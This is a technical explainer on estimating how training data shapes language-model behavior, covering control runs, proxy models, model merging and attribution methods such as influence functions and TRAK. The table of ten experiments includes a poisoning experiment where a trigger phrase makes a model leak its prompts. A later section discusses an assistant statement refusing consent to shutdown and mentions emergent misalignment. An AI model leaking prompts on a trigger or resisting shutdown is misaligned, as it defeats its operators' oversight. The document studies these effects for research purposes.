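At 20,000 H100 hours per run, four conditions with one seed each use 80,000 hours. Five seeds each would use 400,000 hours, which would cost $800,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

Five pairs of these runs would take 200,000 hours, and halving the minimum detectable effect would require about 14 pairs. So most pretraining comparisons have one run per condition, and researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more seeds, more conditions and larger models. Tice and colleagues chose to test more changes to the data on less capable models.

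Cost is a much weaker reason to skip a control run when fine-tuning. At the same speed, one pass over 10 million tokens with a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes on one H100.

Each way of making pretraining comparisons cheaper adds an assumption about how the cheaper experiment relates to the full one. (Attribution methods go furthest, because they estimate the effect without retraining.)

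### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into a single pretraining run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch and changed 3.7 billion of its 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%. Five of the experiments were attempts to replicate earlier results.

| Experiment | Change to training | Tokens changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Texts about invented entities | 26 million | The model answered 25% of questions about them correctly |
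| Mathematical reasoning | Synthetic word problems | 180 million | The model got better at such problems, including some longer than those it trained on |
| Benchmark contamination* | Test questions with their answers | 106 million | Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies by 19 |
| Memorization patterns* | Dialogues with secret tokens at the end | 246 million | The model memorized rare tokens most easily |
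| Verbatim memorization* | Certain passages kept out of training | 1.1 billion | The model still completed 74.4% of them word for word |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the numbers that represent some tokens | 210 million | A statistical test could detect the noise |
| Poisoning* | Conversations in which a trigger phrase makes the assistant repeat the prompt | 235 million | The trigger made the model leak much more of its prompts |
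| Forgetting curves* | Selected batches of text | 19 million | The model predicted a batch best about 25 steps after training on it, then slowly forgot it |
| News articles | Articles from a benchmark for unlearning | 152 million | Not reported |
| Random replacements | Other text from the same corpus | 1.5 billion | Not reported |

The knowledge experiment would have been hard to run with a fixed dataset, because every 1,000 steps an algorithm checked how well the model knew the invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared next. The last experiment came from another group of researchers, who did not know the details of the other nine.

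All five replications reproduced the earlier findings in a newer model, but this is only limited evidence that the experiments didn't interfere with each other. Contamination, for example, had a smaller effect than in the original study. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute this to forgetting, which is probably right, but they did not train the same model with only the contaminated questions, so they can't rule out some interference from the other experiments.

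The ten experiments together hardly changed the model's general performance. The treated model's loss on ordinary text was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the control, and its accuracy on benchmark questions outside the experiments was 55.15%, compared with 55.51%.

### Testing for interference

The approach assumes that the result of each experiment would be the same without the other nine. Wei and colleagues checked a similar assumption for the Hubble models by training three more models from scratch. Bordt and Pawelczyk's test, which they call continual pretraining dependence testing, is much cheaper and can be done before the main run:

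1. Take a checkpoint from an existing run. They used OLMo 2 1B after 100,000 steps.
2. Train it for another 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments and subtract the values expected without any intervention.
4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat this for each of the other experiments. The results form a grid, with each experiment's effect on its own outcome along the diagonal and its effects on the others everywhere else.
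5. Train the checkpoint once more with the data from every experiment at once, and compare the outcomes with those on the diagonal.
6. To measure the noise, train the checkpoint for 2,000 steps on ordinary data and score it every 100 steps. A change counts as interference only if it is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores.

By these figures, the whole test takes about 6 billion tokens, or 3% of the main run.

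Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the interference test on ten standard benchmarks, which they expected to affect each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also interfered. These results are a useful positive control because they show that the test can detect interference. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no significant interference between their own experiments, in this model or in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

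However, the test is much shorter than the run it is meant to predict. It inserts about 2 million tokens per experiment, while the main run had 180 million tokens of word problems alone, so it could miss interference that builds up slowly. It also can't cover the verbatim memorization experiment, which accounts for about 30% of the changed tokens, because the checkpoint has already trained on the passages that experiment keeps out. The noise margin is also fairly wide, and an effect inside it could still matter for an experiment designed to detect small differences.

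A shared control run still needs to be repeated with different seeds. All ten experiments depend on the same initial weights and data order, so one unlucky run could distort several results at once.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments in one training run when the outcomes respond strongly to small changes in the data, and they advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior. Tice and colleagues, for example, could not have put their alignment and misalignment documents in the same run, because both sets affect the same choices. The method suits memorized facts and trigger phrases much better than broad dispositions.

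### Starting late and reusing released runs

The treated and control runs can also share all of their training except the last stage. For Tice and colleagues' models, midtraining takes 9% of the tokens, or about 1,800 H100 hours. Tice and colleagues also tried a final stage of only 1 billion tokens, which would take about 36 H100 hours by the same estimate.

A late-stage comparison assumes that data has the same effect late in training as it would have had throughout. This held reasonably well for their alignment documents but not for their misalignment documents, whose effect on the finished model reversed depending on when they were added. The comparison also can't show what would have happened if the model had never seen certain data in pretraining.

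Repeating only the late stage with new seeds measures how much that stage's results vary when training starts from a single checkpoint, but a model from another pretraining run might have responded differently to the same data.

Reusing a released run as the control halves the compute needed for a pair of runs. Banaei and colleagues did this with AI2's midtraining run of OLMo 2. They needed the data, its order, and the optimizer state at the starting checkpoint, all of which AI2 had released. They checked every inserted chunk against a list they had fixed in advance, and a sample of the unchanged chunks against the originals. Because AI2 released midtraining runs with three seeds, other researchers can get a rough noise estimate for the control without training anything.

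A released run often has the wrong length or learning-rate schedule. Bordt and Pawelczyk's control came from an AI2 run on 4 trillion tokens, about 19 times as many as their budget allowed. They trained their own model on AI2's schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. To get a matching control, they took AI2's checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered its learning rate the same way, which took a tenth of the compute of a full 100,000-step run.

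The remaining risk is that the two setups differ in some unintended way. For example, hardware and software differences may have contributed to the spillover in the OLMo 2 experiment.

### LoRA on a sample of the data

The cheapest test is to fine-tune a finished model on a sample of the suspect data, usually with LoRA. Most of the saving comes from using a small sample and skipping pretraining. LoRA mainly saves memory, because the optimizer stores data for far fewer weights. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* notes that LoRA adds operations, although it can still speed up training across many processors by reducing the data they exchange.

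*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a proxy treatment, and gives the example of fine-tuning on math data to learn about the effect of pretraining on it. Fine-tuning shows whether the data can change a finished model, but not whether the same data caused an existing behavior when it was scattered among hundreds of billions of other tokens during pretraining.

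LoRA can substitute for full fine-tuning, but it changes the model differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that LoRA moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. In its setup, LoRA also left the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back unchanged, while full fine-tuning altered them. The dispute over subliminal learning shows how much these differences can matter.

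LoRA and full fine-tuning can also give similar results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares them on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds each. At first LoRA was about 2 points behind and the comparison was inconclusive. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the difference passed an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point.

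Tuning the learning rate also lowered LoRA's standard deviation across seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65, so an experiment needs about a ninth as many runs for the same precision. It seems worth trying a few learning rates before running more seeds.

### Small proxy models

Researchers can also repeat the whole comparison with a smaller model. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, a model a tenth of the size trains on a tenth of the tokens, so it costs about 1% as much to train. About 100 pairs of these smaller runs would cost the same as one pair of Tice and colleagues' runs.

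Using small models for control runs assumes that data affects small and large models in the same way. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption for the choice of a pretraining corpus by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Choosing the better of two corpora based on results from 150-million-parameter models gave the same answer as using billion-parameter models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the compute. Extrapolating from several small sizes with eight versions of a scaling law did no better for the same compute.

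Some of the wrong choices were probably between nearly tied corpora, since the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points at the largest size. The result also depended heavily on the test. Models that used a hundred-thousandth of the compute gave useful predictions for ARC-Easy, while for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only better-than-trivial predictions came from partly trained copies of the large models.

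Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy helped on several tests. With this measure, 0.01% of the compute was enough to choose correctly more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including two for programming. The probability can respond to the data even if a small model never gets a hard question right.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found something similar in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models on ten datasets and compared the losses of small models with those of a 760-million-parameter model. Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute, and their losses closely tracked the large model's, even on some tests where their accuracy was no better than chance. The losses of 40-million-parameter models tracked the large model's poorly on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. *Olmix* (2026), which studies how to choose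 the proportions of different kinds of text, reports a rank correlation of 0.896 between models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters.

These are good results for choosing pretraining data, but the datasets often differed in most of their text. Matched datasets for a control run differ much less, so their effects are usually smaller and easier to rank incorrectly.

A proxy's training settings can reverse its conclusions too. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original corpus won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation of how one training step changes the loss on a test set:

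**change in loss ≈ −η (g_test · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg**

η is the learning rate, g and g_test are the gradients on the training data and the test set, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. At a low learning rate, the first term dominates, which depends on how well g aligns with g_test. At a higher rate, the second term can outweigh it and change the ranking of the datasets.

Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets using small models, then again using larger models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used low ones.

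The advice is better suited to choosing data for a future model, whose developers will tune the settings to the data, than to control runs, which are meant to explain a model already trained with particular settings. A very low learning rate may also prevent the behavior from appearing, as it largely did with GPT-4o's emergent misalignment.

Other evidence suggests that the effects of timing and repetition do not carry over well between model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-derived dataset gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the broad pattern of which data contributes at which stage is similar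 across sizes, but several shifts come later in smaller models.

The most serious problem for research on behavior is that a small model may be unable to show the behavior. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their ten experiments at other sizes, the trigger phrase worked even in a model with 179 million parameters, but the word problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code consistently produced emergent misalignment only in far larger models. A null result from a small proxy is therefore weak evidence about a large model, though a clear effect is at least a good reason to test further.

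*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that experiments on proxies alone can't establish whether their results carry over. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the effect with many small pairs and then train at least one pair at full size to see whether the result is in the expected range.

### Merging models trained on separate data

If researchers want to try removing many different groups of data, they can avoid training on the same text over and over. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) describe how in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*. They start with one partly trained model, divide the remaining data into parts of equal size, and train a separate copy of the model on each part. To imitate a model trained on some combination of parts, they average the weights of the matching copies:

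**θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λₖ (θₖ − θ₀)**

θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θₖ for the weights after training on part k, and λₖ for that part's share of the combination. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the customer-service company has 20 agents with the same number of transcripts each, and wants to know whose replies made the model agreeable. Leaving out each agent in turn takes 20 runs on 95% of the data, which together use as much compute as 19 full runs. With merging, the company would train 20 copies of the model, each on one agent's transcripts, using as much compute as one full run. It could then leave out any agent by averaging the other 19 copies.

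Na and colleagues tested the method on research papers and Wikipedia articles, using models with 130 million parameters. For pairs of parts, the merged model's perplexity on text from other sources correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with that of a model trained on both parts. For 231 combinations of academic fields, they estimated that merging would take 640 GPU hours, compared with 2,688 for training a model on every combination. Merged small models also predicted the ranking of models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.926.

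The correlation was lower on new text from the same fields as the training data, at 0.77 for combinations of three parts. A high correlation also doesn't mean the perplexities are equal, so merging is better for finding which removal has the largest effect than for measuring that effect.

Averaging assumes that training on one part of the data doesn't change what the model learns from another. *MergeMix* (2026) shows mathematically that for short training at a low learning rate, averaging's error comes only from such interactions. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) treats updates of about 10% as small enough for the approximation. Na and colleagues' copies also shared 42 billion tokens of training before they separated, and had at most 27 billion afterward. Na and colleagues do not know how much shared training the method needs.

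Some behaviors depend on the interactions that averaging leaves out. When the bridge's name and opening year are in separate documents, for example, neither copy can learn when it opened, and their average probably can't either. Nadaf's experiment is another reason for caution, because mixing the data and merging the models gave reliably different results. Na and colleagues measured only perplexity, so the company would need to check a few merged models against real training runs before using merged models to measure agreement with false statements.

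### Costs and risks compared

The costs below are relative to a full pretraining run of the kind that Tice and colleagues did.

| Saving | Cost | What could make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experiments in one run | A tenth of a run per experiment, plus about 3% of a run for the interference test | The experiments affect each other, or one unlucky seed affects them all |
| Changing only a late stage | 9% for midtraining, 0.2% for a final billion tokens | The data would have had a different effect earlier, or pretraining had already taught the behavior |
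| Reusing a released run as the control | Nothing for the control, or about 10% if its last steps need repeating | The runs differ in hardware, software or settings as well as data |
| LoRA on a sample of the data | About 0.002% for 10 million tokens | Fine-tuning elicits something that pretraining on the data would not have caused, or the sample is too small |
| A proxy model a tenth of the size | About 1% | The behavior appears only in larger models, or the ranking depends on the learning rate |
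| Merging models trained on separate parts | About one pass over the data for all the parts, then almost nothing per combination | The behavior depends on several parts together, or perplexity is a poor guide to it |

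## How attribution methods estimate the effect without retraining

Every shortcut in the table above still requires some new training, which training data attribution methods mostly try to avoid. These methods give each training example a score, usually computed from a finished model, and many treat the score as a prediction of what would change if the model were trained without that example.

Most of these methods need a measurement f that varies smoothly with the model's weights, so a rate counted from sampled answers won't work. The customer-service company could instead use the log-probability of a reply that agrees with a false statement, minus the log-probability of a reply that corrects it, averaged over its test questions. The choice of measurement can reverse a result, as it did in Nadaf's experiment.

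### The influence function

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start by giving one example, z, an adjustable weight ε in training. With n examples, a loss L and model weights θ, training then minimizes

**(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)**

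Ordinary training has ε = 0. Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which removes it from the data. The formula follows in four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, where J is the average loss.
2. When ε changes, θ has to move to keep that sum at zero. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J.
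3. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z), and setting ε = −1/n moves the weights by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. The dot product of that movement with ∇f gives the change in the measurement.

**change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)**

The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing an example moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

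A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 6 with squared loss, (θ − z)². The best fit is the mean, 3. If f is θ itself, then ∇f = 1. For the example 6, ∇L is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and H is 2, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by (1/4) × (−6/2) = −0.75. The true change is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples, although removing 6 also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing the prediction by 1 − 1/4 gives the exact change. With n examples, the true change from removing one is n/(n − 1) times the prediction, so the error is negligible for one example in a large dataset, but it grows with the size of the group removed. For example, the score for 3 is zero because 3 equals the mean, so the scores for 3 and 6 add up to −0.75, but removing both lowers the mean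 by 1.5.

The formula is attractive because reusing it takes little computation. Once we have H⁻¹∇f for a measurement, we can score any training example by taking the dot product of that vector with the example's gradient and dividing by n.

### What breaks in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it. A large network has many settings of the weights that fit the data about equally well, and a run with another seed can end up at a different one. In some directions the loss is flat, so H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero, although step 1 requires it to be. The loss may also curve downward in some directions, where the formula can get the sign of the effect wrong.

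The formula also uses only the final weights, so it gives an example the same score whether the model trained on it in the first batch or the last, although timing mattered in the OLMo 2 experiment. Separate training stages make the problem worse because a fine-tuned model is usually no longer at a minimum for its pretraining data. Pooling the pretraining and fine-tuning data treats the model as if it were at a minimum for both.

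H is also far too large to store, let alone invert, for a model with a billion parameters, where it has 10¹⁸ entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

### Damping and EK-FAC

Attribution methods usually handle flat and downward-curving directions by replacing H with G + λI. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs changed linearly with its weights. With the usual losses, this curvature is never negative. The damping term λ is a small positive number added to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, while damping with λ = 0.01 reduces that factor to about 91.

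G is as large as H. Researchers used to find its inverse's product with a gradient iteratively, which often took thousands of steps per measurement, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature):

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of G.
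2. Run text through the model, sample tokens from its predictions, and record each layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs.
3. Average the products of the inputs into one matrix, A, and the products of the gradients into another, S. Approximate the layer's block by the Kronecker product of A and S, which treats inputs and gradients as independent.
4. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, which together give a set of directions for the whole block. Measure how much the gradients really vary along each direction.
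5. To apply the inverse, express ∇f in these directions, divide each component by its measured variance plus λ, and convert back.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block of G has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. A, S and the list of variances have only 16.8 million entries each.

The curvature needs fitting only once, but finding the most influential examples still takes a gradient for every candidate. Grosse and colleagues reduced this computation by considering only passages that shared distinctive words with the query, or by processing dozens of queries together so that each training gradient could be used for all of them. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also included only the weights in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

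"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was an AI assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the training passages with the highest influence scores shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene with a spaceship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

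The scores were computed for the pretrained model, but the assistant's answer came from a fine-tuned one, so the scores leave out whatever fine-tuning contributed. On their own, they can't show that the assistant learned its answer from stories about survival. They were also sensitive to word order, falling almost to zero when a passage put the phrase related to the answer before the phrase related to the prompt.

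EK-FAC's assumptions cause an error that more computation cannot remove. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues therefore use EK-FAC to guide the older iterative method in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). The first step can reproduce the EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it. The combined method takes hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

### Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining

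Damping makes the formula usable, but it also changes what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions are often good estimates of something other than leave-one-out retraining (training again without one example). They divide the mismatch into five parts:

| Part | Difference between retraining and the formula |
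|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining starts from fresh weights, while the formula describes a move away from the trained ones |
| Proximity | Damping penalizes large moves |
| Non-convergence | Retraining can fit the other examples better, while the formula tries to hold the model's predictions on them fixed |
| Linearization | The formula extends a straight line from a tiny change in an example's weight to its full removal |
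| Solver | The calculation of H⁻¹∇f is approximate |

Only linearization and the solver are errors of estimation. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence change the counterfactual itself. Bae and colleagues call the new one the proximal Bregman response function. It consists of the weights that minimize

**(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²**

where θₛ is the trained model's weights. Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on example i has moved. With the usual loss for language models, keeping D small amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the real labels. The second term raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. So the new counterfactual is a finished model, adjusted to fit z less well while changing as little else as possible.

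With λ = 0, the minimum for the four numbers is at θ = 2, the same as with retraining. The two counterfactuals agree here because this model's loss has a single minimum and training reached it.

Bae and colleagues tested the argument by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from models that ranged from logistic regression to a small language model. All five parts of the mismatch were small in logistic regression. In the neural networks, warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of it. In one small network for recognizing digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the new counterfactual and −0.55 with retraining from scratch.

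They argue that the new counterfactual is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples, which seems right, but it is a weaker substitute for a control run. They treat the effect of further training on the other examples as a nuisance, which a control run with the same number of steps as the treated run largely avoids. A small adjustment to a finished model also can't show whether the model would have developed a behavior in the first place. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

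The suspect data is usually a group of examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the objective to groups by including the loss of every example in the group. But the influence function is still a linear approximation, and Bae and colleagues found that the error from this approximation rose sharply as they removed more data.

### TRAK and projected gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compress the gradients instead of approximating the curvature layer by layer:

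1. Treat the model's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values, with each example's gradient as its input features. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have an accurate leave-one-out formula.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to k numbers while roughly preserving dot products.
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula to the compressed gradients.
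4. Repeat this for several separately trained models, average the scores, and shrink small ones to zero.

In its simplified form, the score from one model is

**ℓ′(z) × φ_f · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_z**

where φ_f and φ_z are the compressed gradients for the measurement and the example, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and ℓ′(z) is the slope of the loss on z with respect to the model's output. The full formula also has a denominator, which works like the 1 − 1/4 that corrected the estimate for the mean. Park and colleagues leave it out because it makes little difference in practice.

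If k is 4,096, the matrix to invert has 16.8 million entries however large the model is. The compressed gradients are also small enough to store, so scoring a new measurement doesn't require another pass over the training data, whereas with EK-FAC it does.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyzed how much error each step adds. The leave-one-out formula adds little, but linearization and compression can both add a lot. They conclude that TRAK can separate strongly influential examples from weak ones but doesn't preserve the exact ranking. They also find that compression can shrink the scores of strongly influential examples by a factor of about k/d, where d is the number of parameters, so a score's size is not a usable estimate of the change in f. Their main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes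 most fine-tuning.

### Following the training path

Other methods use the training run itself, so they can account for when the model trained on each example. The simplest, TracIn, multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the gradients for z and f at each of several checkpoints, then adds up the results. The total estimates how much the training steps on z changed f at the time, but leaves out how later steps altered those changes.

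Suppose we fit θ to the four numbers by gradient descent, with all four in every batch and a learning rate of 0.1. Once θ reaches 3, the example 6 pushes it up by 0.15 at every step, and 1 and 2 together push it down by 0.15. The model no longer changes, but the total for 6 keeps rising, by 15 over the next 100 steps.

Unrolled differentiation avoids this by following each push through the rest of training. Write r for the estimated change in the final weights if z were removed. At each step with learning rate η and a batch of B examples, r becomes

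**(I − ηH) r + (η/B) ∇L(z)**

with the second term included only if z is in the batch. For the four numbers, 1 − ηH is 0.8, so each push loses a fifth of its remaining effect at every step. The total settles at −0.75, the same value as the influence function.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If gradient descent settles into a minimum, then under some technical conditions r converges to the influence function plus a path-dependent component in the flat directions. This justifies influence functions better than the usual derivation does, because it allows for many minima. But it still requires training to run long enough to settle, and most language models probably aren't trained that long.

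Exact unrolling used to require storing the weights from every step. As of 2024, the largest network on which anyone had done it had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Their approximation, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments). It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the gradient by

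**(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ**

In steep directions, where the curvature σ is large, this factor is about 1/σ, as in the influence function. In flat directions it is about ηK, because the weights can move only so far in K steps at learning rate η. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) has much the same effect, so it also roughly models training that stops early. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the matching λ is 0.1.

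Each later segment multiplies the effect by exp(−ηKσ), so the effect shrinks fastest in directions of high curvature. By treating pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments, SOURCE can estimate how pretraining data affects the fine-tuned model.

*MAGIC* presents a method of the same name that calculates the derivative exactly. The method starts from f at the end of training and works backward, reloading the model's weights and the batch at each step and adding up the contribution of every example's weight. To avoid storing the model's weights from every step, it saves some and efficiently recomputes the rest.

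One backward pass scores every training example for one measurement, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The measurement can be an average over many test questions, so studying one behavior may take only one pass. Scoring the examples separately for each question would take one pass per question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer passes by running them on weighted combinations of the questions and estimating the individual scores from the results.

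The counterfactual in MAGIC is close to a twin run in which z's loss is set to zero wherever z appears. But even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction, so the prediction for the four numbers would still be −0.75.

MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and many standard procedures don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

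### Datamodels

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, do require retraining, but each new model provides information about many examples at once. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, measures f on each, and fits a regression that predicts f from which examples were in the subset:

**f(S) ≈ Σ βᵢ, summed over the examples i in subset S**

The coefficient βᵢ is the score of example i. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero. The method doesn't require gradients, so f can be a rate measured from sampled answers.

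Park and colleagues estimate that accurate datamodels can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. That many runs would be impractical for pretraining but is sometimes feasible for fine-tuning. At the training speed assumed earlier, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on half of a 10-million-token dataset takes about ten minutes on one H100. Ten thousand such runs would take about 1,700 H100 hours, less than a tenth of the compute needed to pretrain the model once. If the customer-service company scored its 20 agents instead of individual transcripts, it would have only 20 coefficients to estimate and would need far fewer runs.

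A datamodel's scores depend on the size of the subsets. For example, among all pairs drawn from 1, 2, 3 and 6, the means of pairs that include 6 average 4, and the means of the other pairs average 2. The difference of 2 is the effect of swapping 6 for a typical other number in a dataset half the size, while removing 6 from the full dataset lowers the mean by only 1. Random subsets also sometimes leave out an example's near-duplicates, so a datamodel can assign credit to redundant examples whose effect leave-one-out retraining would not detect.

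| Method | Inputs | Main cost | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | The final weights and the training data | One curvature fit, then a gradient for each candidate example | The finished model, adjusted slightly to fit z less well |
| TRAK | Several trained models and the training data | Training the models, then one gradient per example for each | The average result of retraining without z, if the model were linear |
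| TracIn | Checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient per example for each checkpoint | None, because it adds up immediate changes |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule | The cost of the EK-FAC method for each checkpoint | The average result of training without z, over different data orders |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | Three to five training runs per measurement | The same run without z |
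| Datamodels | Models trained on random subsets | Thousands of training runs or more | The average difference that z makes to a random subset |

### Tokens and documents

For language models, a gradient-based score also depends on how the method combines the gradients of individual tokens. The method normally averages them, so a few important words in a long document can have little effect on the score.

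*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient equals the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), multiplied by 1 − p. If a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the loss gradient on that token is only a hundredth of the negative log-odds gradient. The words that taught the model the fact may therefore contribute very little to the document's score.

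Yu and colleagues replace the loss with the negative log-odds and average only the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top ten. This makes sense for finding the source of a fact, but it departs from the derivation of the influence function. The model was trained on the standard loss, so the modified score no longer estimates the effect of giving a document less weight in that training run.

### Effects on the spread of outcomes

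Most attribution methods predict a change in one model or in an average over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' distributional attribution instead predicts how the distribution of outcomes would change. Suppose every model the customer-service company trains agrees with about 20% of false statements. If the company trains without one agent's transcripts, half of the models agree with none and half agree with 40%. The average is unchanged, so a score based on it would be zero, even though removing the transcripts changes how the models behave.

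To estimate such effects, a researcher trains several models with different seeds and uses unrolled differentiation or influence functions to predict how the measurement would change in each one. The researcher then compares the distribution of the original values with that of the predicted values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the difference in means, the difference in variances and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to produce the other.

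In a small regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers predicted which images to remove to make the results vary less, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

They also defend influence functions against the criticism that they fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of outcomes, so detecting the change can take many runs. If the predictions don't match a few retrained models, the cause may therefore be noise in the retraining. The defense is reasonable, but the same noise makes it hard to show that the scores for single examples are right.

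### Scores without a counterfactual

Cheaper methods don't try to predict what would happen without an example. They measure whether it resembles or displays the behavior.

Text similarity is the simplest method. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the document's length. It doesn't need the model. Other methods compare representations, such as the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each text. In the paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues note that similarity scores have no link to the counterfactual of retraining without the data and can't identify examples that work against a behavior.

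An activation probe scores training examples by how strongly the behavior is represented in the model's activations. The researcher runs the model on texts that show the behavior and texts that don't, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the average activation on the second set from the average on the first gives a direction, w. Training a linear classifier on the activations can also give a direction. The score of a training example is the dot product of w with the example's activations, averaged over its tokens. A stricter version subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt, so an example gets a positive score only if it shows more of the behavior than the model already does. Probing takes one forward pass per example and no gradients, but it requires access to the model's activations.

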